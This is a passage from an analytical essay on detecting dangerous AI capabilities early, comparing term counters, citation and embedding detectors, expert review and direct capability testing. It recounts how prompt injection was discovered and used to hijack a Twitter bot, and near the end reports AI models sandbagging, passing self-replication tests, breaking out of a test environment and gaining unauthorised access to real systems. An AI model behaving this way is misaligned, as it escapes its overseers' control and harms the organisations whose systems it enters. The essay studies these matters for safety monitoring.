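According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". Selvi (2022) writes in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* that the report remained under responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw keeps it quiet while the developer deals with it. On 5 September, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues described attacks of this kind on GPT-3 in a preprint, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. On 11 September, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, published examples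 on Twitter. The next day, Willison (2022) gave the problem the name that caught on, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The AI Incident Database records that within days Twitter users had hijacked an automated account that posted about remote jobs.

On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user asked in a tweet whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack", by analogy with SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases. Willison, whom Wikipedia credits with coining the term, later pointed to this tweet. The phrase was therefore public for four months before many people used it, a similar but shorter delay than the one for "Semantic Web".

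### When each method could have raised an alarm

The table gives the earliest plausible date for each kind of alarm. "Documented" means a record of the event exists. "Inferred" means that the date follows from how the method works, since nobody ran these detectors at the time.

| | Step-by-step prompting | Face-swapped video | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions before the name caught on | "Factoring", "amplification", "scratchpad" | "Face replacement", "facial reenactment", "face swapping" | "Command injection" |
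| First known public trace | July 2020 (documented) | 2011 (documented) | 13 May 2022 (documented) |
| Name begins to spread | January 2022 (documented) | December 2017 (documented) | September 2022 (documented) |
| Term counter, using monthly data | Spring 2022 (inferred) | December 2017, on Reddit (inferred) | September 2022, on Twitter (inferred) |
| Term counter, using the emergence score on papers | End of 2024 (inferred) | End of 2020 (inferred) | End of 2024 (inferred) |
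| Citation detector | First half of 2022 (inferred) | 2017 (inferred) | 2023 (inferred) |
| Embedding detector, preprints only | Late 2021 (inferred) | Late 2016 (inferred) | September 2022 (inferred) |
| Embedding detector, with forums and social media | July 2020 (inferred) | Late 2016 (inferred) | May 2022 (inferred) |
| Alert human | July 2020 (users' discovery documented, alarm inferred) | 2016 (inferred) | May 2022 (documented) |

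The emergence score is slow because a term has to appear in at least three different years. A counter that detects bursts in monthly data could flag a term much sooner, but still only after the name has spread.

The citation dates are late because forum posts and tweets rarely have reference lists. Shared references could have linked the 2021 papers on step-by-step reasoning, but hundreds of other papers on language models cited much of the same work. A citation detector would probably not have grouped the 2021 papers until later papers cited them together.

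The embedding dates are best cases, because they assume that the program was monitoring the right forum and rated the right post as unusual. A detector such as BERTrend would also have needed a second, similar post within the same period. The 2016 face-swapping preprint might not have stood out at all, because the program would have grouped it with years of earlier research on faces.

Humans have the best results in the table, noticing step-by-step prompting about 18 months before it was named and prompt injection four months before. The Cefalu case is the clearest because Cefalu recognised the problem and reported it. The AI Dungeon players also knew they had found something interesting, but may not have seen any reason for alarm.

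No single source was first every time. Step-by-step prompting appeared first among players, face swapping appeared first in research, and prompt injection appeared first in a private report and a tweet. An analyst who read only preprints would have learned of step-by-step prompting more than a year after the players did. The same analyst would have learned of prompt injection almost four months after the first tweet about it, though a few days before Goodside's examples.

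### Reading communities that change their words

If forums sometimes come first, an analyst needs a way to read them without knowing the vocabulary. Computer scientists have worked on a harder version of this problem, in which drug dealers and other criminals change their words on purpose. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, built a system called Cantreader that looks for ordinary words used in strange ways. On Reddit, "popcorn" tends to appear near "eat". On Silk Road, an illegal online market, it could mean marijuana and appear near "buds". Cantreader works as follows:

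1. It learns two embeddings for each word, one from criminal forums and one from Reddit. A low similarity between them suggests a hidden meaning.
2. It compares the word's use on Reddit with its use on Wikipedia, and drops the word if these differ too much. "Damage", for example, looks suspicious only because Reddit users so often discuss it in computer games.
3. It predicts a broad category for each remaining word, such as drugs or software.

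Yuan and colleagues ran the system on 375,993 discussion threads from four criminal forums, and it reported 3,462 words. It found 598 of 774 known jargon words, a recall of 77%. The researchers checked 200 of the reported words that were not on the known list and judged 182 of them correct, a precision of 91%.

That precision is surprisingly high. The researchers set the threshold for the first comparison so that about 5% of ordinary words would fall below it by chance. One of their runs had a vocabulary of 75,419 words, so that would be about 3,800 words, more than the system reported in total. The second comparison removes some of these, but it would have to remove nearly all of them to leave so few errors.

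In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) report that they could not reproduce Cantreader's result, even after contacting the original team several times. When they ran Cantreader on their own data about drugs, none of its top 20 suggestions was on their list of known euphemisms. They also found that the system was very sensitive to its settings.

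Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that starts with the formal names of forbidden things, such as "heroin", and blanks them out wherever they occur. It discards sentences that give few clues, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", and uses a language model to find other words that would fit the remaining blanks. Words that fit many of the blanks are likely euphemisms. Between 40% and 45% of the top 20 suggestions were correct for drugs, weapons and sex.

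The true figure for drugs was probably somewhat higher, because the official list of drug slang was incomplete. The researchers examined ten supposed false positives and judged that only five were wrong. They did not measure recall, because some words on the list never appeared in their data and others appeared only in their ordinary sense. A second program ranked possible meanings for each euphemism. For drugs, its first choice was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing among 33 possibilities.

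Both methods work best on words that a community uses often. Cantreader ignores any word that appears in fewer than 20 different contexts in either collection, which rules out most new coinages. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this weakness by hiding 22 drug terms from the programs during training and leaving only 20 sentences containing each term. Cantreader found none of the terms. The paper's own method found 53% of them, but only 0.461% of the words it flagged were correct.

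*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on political "dog whistles", phrases that seem harmless to most people but carry a second message for a particular group. It gave programs a fifth of the known phrases and had them look for the rest in seven million tweets.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, jargon on criminal forums | 91% | 77% |
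| Zhu and colleagues, top 20 suggestions | 40–45% | Not measured |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, rare drug terms | 0.46% | 53% |
| Sasse and colleagues, Twitter, broad search | 0.94% | 60% |
| Sasse and colleagues, Twitter, cautious search | 10% | 1.5% |

The last three rows are the most relevant to early warning, because the terms were rare or new to the program. In both broad searches, more than 99% of the alarms were false. Sasse and colleagues found that recent phrases were harder to detect than old ones, and that their best systems usually fell back on familiar terms. Even these scores may be too high, because the phrases could have been in the language models' training data.

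Newer models do better at recognising coded language when given a single post. Firoozfar and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of 11 ways people disguise meaning, such as respelling a word, using emoji or describing a thing indirectly. This raised its accuracy on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts from 78.5% to 84.3%.

However, 44.8% of those posts contained coded language, far more than an analyst would normally see. Judging by the published scores, the model caught about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At those rates, if only ten posts in 10,000 were coded, the model would find about eight of them and raise about 970 false alarms.

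AI enthusiasts are easier to follow than drug dealers because they usually want people to understand their discoveries, so they explain unfamiliar terms and post examples. But they are also harder to follow, because the method that Zhu and colleagues used needs the formal name of what people are discussing, and a new ability doesn't have one. Cantreader doesn't need a formal name, and could in principle detect that players of a text game had begun to use "Dragon" for a language model. It could not have detected that they had taught the model to reason in steps, because they described this in ordinary words with their ordinary meanings.

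### Signals in code

Code lets an analyst avoid some of these problems, because a program has to list the software libraries it uses, whatever its author calls the project. An unusual combination of libraries may therefore reveal a new kind of work. Suppose that, of a million public projects, 5,000 use a library for running language models and 2,000 use one for renting servers. If programmers chose libraries independently, about 5,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or ten, projects would use both. If the actual number rises from two to 40 in a year, people are probably connecting language models to rented servers for some new purpose. They could be building a system that copies itself or, much more likely, an ordinary web service.

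A second signal is a sudden rise in copies of a code repository. GitHub lets developers copy a whole repository in order to change it, and shows how many have. An analyst could apply a burst detector to these counts, as with citations. Copying takes a few seconds, so the signal can appear within hours. But a prominent recommendation on social media can also cause a burst, and many people never use the copies they make.

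Model downloads, a third signal, can show that people are adopting a model but not what they use it for. The counts are also easy to inflate, because a company's automated tests may download the same model many times a day.

None of the three cases is good evidence that such signals give lead time. The post on "amplification" came with a notebook of results, but the new ability came from the wording of the prompts, so the notebook's list of libraries would not have revealed it. The first prompt injections needed no code, only a sentence of English. Free software for face-swapped video spread widely from December 2017, when the name was already spreading too. Counting copies of the software could still have shown how quickly the ability was reaching ordinary users, which counting research papers could not.

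Researchers could test whether code signals come early by listing every repository whose copying surged in a given month, such as January 2023, then checking how many were linked to an important new ability and how many of those abilities were already well known. Without such a test, the argument for using code as an early warning rests mostly on how quickly programmers can publish code.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

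In all three histories, the ability left a public trace before its name caught on, which is evidence that important abilities can leave early traces. But these cases are famous because the abilities later mattered, so we can learn little from them about how often a trace leads to something important, which an analyst at the time would have needed to know.

Suppose that forum users described 3,000 surprising tricks with language models in a year, and that three of them mattered. An analyst who raised an alarm about every trick would have had a precision of 0.1%, even though the forum would look like an excellent source in hindsight, with a recall of 100% for those three. The real proportion of tricks that matter is unknown, but it could be very low, as it was among the candidate ideas that Zhou and colleagues took from AI abstracts.

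Three cases are also too few to establish that early public traces are common. Even if only 37% of important abilities left one, three abilities chosen at random would all have one about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). And these cases were not chosen at random, because nobody could write this kind of history of an ability that left no trace before it became famous.

Once an ability is well known, its first known trace can also move earlier, because people search old posts for its origins and sometimes find them, as happened with the tweet about prompt injection. In April 2026 *The Atlantic* published an article about the AI Dungeon players, almost six years after their discovery. Nobody searches as hard for the origins of a trick that came to nothing. Each earlier post people find makes the lead time look longer, even though the post was no easier to notice when it was new.

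The discussion under the "amplification" post shows how uncertain things looked at the time. The author believed that anyone patient "with an hour to burn" could reproduce the results. Two readers raised reasonable doubts. One had tried and got a poor answer, and the other warned that the most impressive examples would tend to be those in which it was hardest to see how much the human was contributing. Readers also discussed writing programs in plain English and getting one copy of GPT-3 to check another's output. Both ideas now look far-sighted too, so an analyst would have found several promising leads in one discussion, with no obvious way to rank them.

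The best reply to this objection is that some people recognized the right signal without hindsight. Cefalu thought the flaw serious enough to report to OpenAI four months before it became widely known, which is stronger evidence than an old post that looks important only now. But to judge how well such reports work as warnings, an evaluator would also need to know how many other flaws people reported to OpenAI that spring, and how many of those turned out not to matter.

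A fairer test would start with a date rather than a famous case. Researchers could take all the posts from several AI forums in July 2020, remove the names and later comments, and ask reviewers to choose the 20 most important. They would then follow up every choice, including those that proved unimportant, and check a separate list of important abilities for any that had left no trace in the forums. The reviewers would have to be either people who didn't know the history of chain-of-thought prompting or language models trained only on text from before July 2020.

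## Can an alarm about growth become an alarm about danger?

Noticing a new capability early helps only if someone can also tell whether it is dangerous. Researchers who test detectors have nearly always checked whether a topic later grew, because papers are easy to count. It is much harder to establish whether a capability later made severe harm easier, and almost no one has tried to score a detector on that.

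Klavans and colleagues also measured growth because their users cared about impact. They model impact roughly as the number of papers on a subject multiplied by signs of its momentum, so a subject with a single paper has almost no impact by this measure.

### Growth without danger, and danger without growth

Neural radiance fields are a way to build a three-dimensional scene from ordinary photographs. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, treat them as one of five model cases of an AI topic that suddenly took off. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, the number of papers with this label rose to 31 in 2023 and then began to decline. In a test of growth detection, a detector that flagged the technique in time would have been counted as correct. But the technique, though it may help robots navigate, gave nobody an obvious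 new means of causing severe harm.

With prompt injection, by contrast, attacks came before the research had grown. When Twitter users hijacked an automated account in September 2022, the known literature on the attack was a single preprint, less than two weeks old. The attackers didn't need more research, because a sentence of English was enough. One preprint is far below the minimum size for most detectors.

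A test of growth can count a real danger as a mistake. Gracia scores a topic as a failure if its yearly number of records falls by at least 30% within about three years. COVID-19 was one of the detector's three failures, because researchers wrote less about the disease once the wave had passed.

Gracia also tested whether early growth in the literature on a drug predicts whether the drug survives. Of 125 molecules, 109 survived and 16 failed. The strength of the early signal separated the two groups with an AUC of 49.6%, no better than chance, although the 95% interval runs from 35% to 65% because so few failed. A drug's success is different from an AI capability's danger, but both depend on what the drug or capability does rather than on how much people write about it.

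Growth can still be useful as a first filter. Many dangers come from busy fields, and a topic that attracts hundreds of researchers is likely to produce cheaper and easier tools. But somebody then has to judge whether the topics it picks out are dangerous. Among the fast-growing topics that Khanbayov and Kurban flagged in 2025, AI agents and mechanistic interpretability had grown at similar rates, with the number of papers multiplying by 4.3 and 3.7 in a year. Agents can act by themselves over many steps, which could make several kinds of harm easier, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside a model, partly to make it safer.

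### The published error rates

Khanbayov and Kurban's test is one of the few that concentrate on AI. They analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences and flagged a topic if it met four conditions:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
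- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

In the 2022 data, 71 of 223 topics met all four conditions, and 19 of those had at least tripled by 2025. The method missed another 11 that tripled, including interpretability, which was too old to meet the first condition. Federated learning, a way to train a model on data that stays on separate devices, counted as a false positive although its papers had multiplied by 2.5. The conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that tripled increased its share by only about a third.

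The table lists these results alongside the main ones from earlier sections, including the best-known figures for Augur, reported in *AUGUR* (Salatino, Osborne and Motta, 2018). A dash means no figure is available.

| Method | What counted as an event | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Horizon | True forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in Chinese patents (Babko-Malaya and colleagues) | Term became prominent | – | 61% | 47% | 3 years | No |
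| Emergence score (Liu and Porter) | Term gained share in its field | – | About 55% | – | 3 years | No |
| Burst detection on PubMed (Gracia) | Topic tripled and reached 100 records a year | 1.4% | 38% | – | 3 years | No |
| Gracia's own detector | Same | 1.4% of all topics, 22% of its shortlist | 71% | – | 3 years | No, first verdicts due in 2029 |
| Citation clusters in computing (Klavans and colleagues) | Cluster's share of papers grew by over 8% a year | 5.3% | 43% | 65% | 3 years | No, outcomes helped to set the weights and the number of alarms |
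| Map of Science, old model | Exceptional growth of a cluster | Under 9% | About 10% | – | 3 years | Yes |
| AI conference topics (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Topic at least tripled | 13.5% | 27% | 63% | 1–3 years | Partly |
| Augur, 1999 data (Salatino and colleagues) | Cluster resembled the ancestors of a new topic | – | 86% | 76% | 2 years | No |
| Language models (Zhou and colleagues) | Suggestion matched an idea that later became important | 0.05% of candidate ideas | F1 of 10% | 18.5% at most | Up to 5 years | No |
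| First conservation scan | Issue had widespread effects | – | 33% | – | 10 years | Yes, but the panel judged itself |

Khanbayov and Kurban's test is only partly a forecast. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but chose the conditions after studying five booms, one of which came in 2024.

Few of these rows are comparable, but the 38% for burst detection and the 71% for the new detector are, because Gracia applied the same rule to both over the same years. The comparison still favours the new detector, because Gracia developed it knowing the outcomes and ran burst detection on its original settings. A random list would have had a precision of about 1.5%, so burst detection did well for an old public method. But 10 of its 120 picks shrank by 30% or more, about as many as in a random list.

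The figures for citation clusters in computing and for the Map of Science can also be compared, because both models were built to predict exceptional growth over three years, although the clusters and years differ.

Other comparisons are misleading. Khanbayov and Kurban's 27% and Klavans and colleagues' 43% differ by more than the percentages suggest, because flagged conference topics in the first study were only twice as likely as the average topic to take off, while flagged computing clusters in the second were eight times as likely as the average cluster. Those multiples aren't on the same scale either, because the conference topics' base rate of 13.5% limits even a perfect detector to 7.4 times better than chance. Augur's 86% is not comparable with any other row, because one vague cluster could match dozens of new topics.

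No one has published false-positive or miss rates for BERTrend, corporate scouting networks, artificial canaries or signals in code, or for detecting dangerous AI capabilities specifically. The conservation scan comes closest to scoring real effects, and it relied on a panel of people.

### What happens when danger is rare

Suppose an analyst screens 92,000 research clusters, about the number in the Emerging Technology Observatory's dataset, and 20 of them contain a dangerous capability. The detector flags 70% of the dangerous clusters and 5% of the harmless ones. All these figures except the number of clusters are invented, but the 70% recall is close to the better results in the table.

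The detector flags 14 dangerous clusters and 5% of the other 91,980, which is 4,599. Precision is therefore 14 ÷ 4,613, or 0.3%. If an expert needs half an hour for each alarm, the review takes some 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + flag rate × (1 − base rate))

where the flag rate is the share of harmless clusters that set off an alarm. Since the base rate is only about 0.02%, the flag rate largely determines the result. Reaching the one-in-three precision of the storm forecasts would mean cutting the false positives from 4,599 to 28, a flag rate of 0.03%.

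Now suppose that the experts keep 80% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Dangerous clusters | Harmless clusters | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 20 | 91,980 | 0.02% |
| After the detector | 14 | 4,599 | 0.3% |
| After expert review | About 11 | About 230 | About 5% |

Expert review makes the list about 15 times as precise, but the experts also reject about three dangerous clusters, so the whole process misses nearly half of the 20. The calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If both tend to overrate the same fashionable subjects, more than 230 false alarms will remain.

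Narrowing the search beforehand can achieve almost as much with less work. If specialists could choose 5,000 clusters that contained 15 of the 20 dangerous ones, the same detector would raise about 260 alarms, 10 or 11 of them correct. Reviewing them would take 130 hours instead of 2,300. But the specialists would have to know where to look, and they would miss the five dangerous clusters outside their selection.

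A recall of 70% is also optimistic for a detector built to find growth. Suppose only half of the dangerous clusters grow quickly, and the detector flags 70% of those but only 5% of the rest, the same rate as for any other cluster. Its recall for danger is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 5%, or 37.5%. It would find seven or eight dangerous clusters instead of 14.

### Machines and experts on the same task

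Few studies have compared a detector's choices with those of experts. In an exploratory part of the 2026 study, Gracia used research grants as a record of what experts at eight funders, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), considered promising. For each year from 2017 to 2022, Gracia took the topics each funder had named in the most grants, up to 20 per funder, and checked whether they tripled and reached 100 records, the same rule used for the detector. Between 21% and 36% of the funders' topics did, compared with 71% of the detector's and 22% of topics drawn at random from its shortlist.

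This comparison is unfair to the experts. A funder may rightly support a subject that will never produce many papers, and the detector had the advantage of hindsight. Gracia also matched topics to grants by exact name, so the experts got no credit for grants that described the same work in other words, which is another instance of the naming problem.

The funders often named successful topics before the detector did, though. Of the 63 successful topics on the detector's list, the NIH had already named 56 in a grant, typically almost five years before the detector listed them. But the NIH had also named so many other topics that a mention in one of its grants was almost useless for predicting which would grow. Combining the two methods didn't help much either. Topics that both a funder and the detector had chosen succeeded 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the funder, which was about the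 same as the rate for the detector's whole list.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a different combination, in which a program narrows the field and experts discuss what remains. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) describes a trial for the US Department of Defense. The trial began with papers by the department's own researchers instead of keywords, which could have biased the results towards what people already knew.

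1. Of the 85,643 clusters on the Map of Science, 34,387 contained at least one such paper.
2. The researchers kept clusters in which one of these papers was central or highly cited, and in which other clusters also cited the department's work.
3. They then required the cluster's recent papers to rank in at least the 80th percentile for citations from other clusters, and at least half of its papers to be about AI. This left 17 clusters.
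4. Six experts on AI and defence received the list a week in advance, then met to discuss what was relevant, surprising or missing.

Neural radiance fields ranked first among the 17 clusters, which were ordered by citations from other clusters. The cluster that surprised the experts, on forging images and detecting forgeries, tied for last. They thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. A program that reported only the top ten would have left out the most interesting result for security. The experts also noticed that eight of the clusters, taken together, could improve the navigation of military robots and drones, which no single cluster's score could have shown.

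The list contained no cluster on large language models, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the time papers take to accumulate and to their own selection rules. The experts noticed the gap immediately, which supports including people. But they noticed it only because language models were already famous, and they would not have noticed the absence of a capability they had never heard of.

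The trial produced no error rates, because nobody knows which of the 85,626 rejected clusters the experts would have found alarming. The list was less useful to the participants with the largest personal networks. The automatic key phrases were too vague to explain a cluster, so everyone had to read titles and abstracts. Half an hour per alarm may therefore be an underestimate.

The evidence on forecasting contests is much better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters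 on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test.

A larger team of bots did no better than a smaller one. All 274 bots together trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Entrants in such contests answer questions that have already been written. In the spring round, for example, they had to predict whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. Somebody had decided that this was worth asking and had specified what would count as a yes. Nobody has yet done this for an unnamed capability. Nobody can ask for the probability that AI systems will copy themselves to rented servers by June until somebody has thought of the possibility. Once somebody has written the question, bots could cheaply answer thousands of versions of it, which might help to sort a long list of alarms.

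AI forecasters may be weaker on questions about danger than on elections or company filings. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Judgements about danger usually take that form, for example how much fraud would increase if anyone could imitate a voice. Alexander also calls AI progress an anomaly that the best humans and the best AI forecasters underestimate every year. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI had solved one by September.

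### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Some people would accept thousands of false positives, because a single miss could be a catastrophe. The simplest version of their argument compares two costs. A response is worthwhile if

precision > cost of the response ÷ loss that a timely response would prevent

Suppose acting on a correct alarm prevents a loss of $1 billion. The break-even points below use that figure and some costs, all of them invented.

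| Response to each alarm | Cost | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the papers for half an hour | $50 | 0.000005% |
| Commission an independent test | $20,000 | 0.002% |
| Delay a product by two months | $50 million | 5% |

The detector's raw alarms have a precision of 0.3%, which is easily enough to justify reading and even testing, but far too low to justify a delay. Expert review raises precision to 4.6%, which is still just too low for a delay.

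Much of the disagreement is about the size of the loss. If a correct alarm prevented a loss of $100 billion, a delay would be worthwhile at a precision of 0.05%, which even the raw alarms meet. But acting on all 4,613 alarms would cost about $230 billion, almost all of it from delaying harmless research. Someone who fears human extinction can justify nearly any response this way, which is one reason others distrust the calculation.

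People on the other side worry that after repeated false alarms, everyone will ignore the correct ones. A reviewer who spends 100 hours on 200 of the raw alarms has a 54% chance of finding nothing dangerous, and could naturally start skimming. Suppose that tired reviewers recognise only 40% of the dangerous clusters they see, while fresh ones recognise 80%. The tired reviewers would then find between five and six of the 14. A stricter detector that caught only ten dangerous clusters, but flagged 1% of the harmless ones instead of 5%, would give its reviewers about 930 alarms. If that kept them fresh, they would find eight, so accepting more false positives can lead to more misses.

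Public warnings have another drawback. Some people who work on AI safety argue that the public will stop listening if the field makes too many alarming claims, and that rewarding early warnings encourages people to exaggerate weak evidence. Storm forecasters have an easier task. Klavans and colleagues note that a forecast of bad weather leads people to board up their windows or change their travel plans. Those precautions are minor, and within days everyone knows whether the storm came. A warning about an AI capability may stay unresolved for years, and in the meantime the people who issued it can't earn trust from being right or learn from being wrong.

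Both sides could accept a process that requires stronger evidence for larger responses. This is consistent with Ansoff's advice to begin with small steps. An unreliable alarm does little harm if it goes only to a few reviewers who expect most alarms to be false. Deciding the later responses in advance would also help, because an ambiguous warning is hard to discuss calmly once a company's product or a government's reputation depends on the answer.

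In the invented example, independent tests of the 241 clusters that survive expert review would cost about $4.8 million. If the tests confirmed 90% of the real dangers and wrongly confirmed 2% of the rest, about ten dangerous clusters and five harmless ones would remain. Precision would be almost 70%, far more than a two-month delay requires. The process would miss the other ten dangerous clusters, six of them because the detector never flagged them.

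## Are the signs public at all?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that all 20 dangerous capabilities appeared somewhere in published research. Critics of public scanning reject that assumption. They point out that AI companies build the strongest systems and use them before anyone outside can read about them, so scanning papers, code and forums will reveal capabilities late, however good the method. They would rather test the systems directly and require companies to disclose the results.

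### What stays inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provides some recent evidence for this view. More than two dozen sources told Mills, an Axios reporter, about internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. One debate is whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use instead of releasing them. If the companies did that, outsiders would lose even the late evidence they now get when a model goes on sale.

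The article's sources are anonymous and it gives no measurement of the gap, but outsiders can see some signs of it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone who read about the proof could infer that a very capable system existed. But Anthropic chose to publicise that result, and it would have good reasons not to publicise a new way to break into computers.

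METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had unusual access to private evidence. Between August and October 2026, a small team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the test scores.

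METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the report's reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out.

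Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump in progress, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models rule that reading out, but they raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The 1.7 figure was already in the documentation of one of Anthropic's models.

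Company summaries can also hide how close a model is to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

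METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

### Testing for the ability itself

A direct test gives an AI system a task and checks whether it succeeds, so it doesn't matter what researchers call the ability. A system that can copy itself to another computer will pass the same test whether its developers write about "self-exfiltration", "autonomous replication" or nothing. Developers can also run the test long before anyone writes a paper about the ability.

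The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, normally running each task ten times on each model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes what repeated tests have revealed about models released up to October 2025.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
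| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success, 2023 | 60%, 2025 |
| Length of security tasks that models can complete unaided | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |

The third row is close to the running example of self-copying AI systems. The success rate in these tests rose twelvefold, whereas a term counter would not have flagged the three groups' twelve papers. The tasks are simplified, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But the results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

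Tests can come much closer to measuring danger than growth detectors can, and they can give officials a number to use when deciding whether to act. In one of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

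Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It found that some models can deliberately perform badly when told to, which is known as sandbagging. Testers can run out of hard tasks too. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

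Outside testers also depend on the company. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

Somebody outside the company also has to receive the results in time. *A Zoning Taxonomy for Precursory Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way to arrange this. A precursory capability is a lesser ability on the way to a dangerous one, much like the canaries that Cremer and Whittlestone proposed. The scheme works roughly as follows:

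1. Experts choose a dangerous capability as a red line and break it down into precursory capabilities.
2. They sort these into zones according to how close each one is to the red line.
3. When a company's internal tests reveal a precursory capability, the company tells a government AI safety institute before it releases the model.
4. The institute protects the information more strictly as the zones approach the red line, if necessary by classifying it, and shares it with institutes in other countries.

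In the self-copying example, completing long tasks without help might belong in an outer zone, and copying files to another machine in an inner one. An institute could learn that a model had reached the inner zone while the model was still private, earlier than any detector based on published text could show it.

### The naming problem inside the laboratory

A test exists only for a capability that someone has already described. The UK institute can measure self-replication because people imagined it and designed tasks for it. Zones and canaries have the same limitation. A company could run every test on its list and still miss a capability that nobody had thought of.

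Companies have promised little to prevent this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrate on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The median score for identifying risks of all kinds was 16%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 47%. These scores measure written promises, and some companies may do more than they promise or may have changed their policies since the evaluation came out in December 2025.

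The usual remedy is open-ended testing, in which skilled people explore a model without a fixed list of tasks and follow up on anything surprising. METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task as well as the 38 software tasks, and saw it choose poorly which measures of success to focus on. A test that recorded only whether a program worked could easily have missed this.

Open-ended testing has no known miss rate, so a team that finds nothing can't tell how much it overlooked. Rare behaviour also takes many attempts to find. If a model does something in 1% of runs, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100.

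### Full access and late discovery

Companies also keep transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a test. These could reveal unexpected abilities, but only if someone examines them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic responded by reviewing its own past tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

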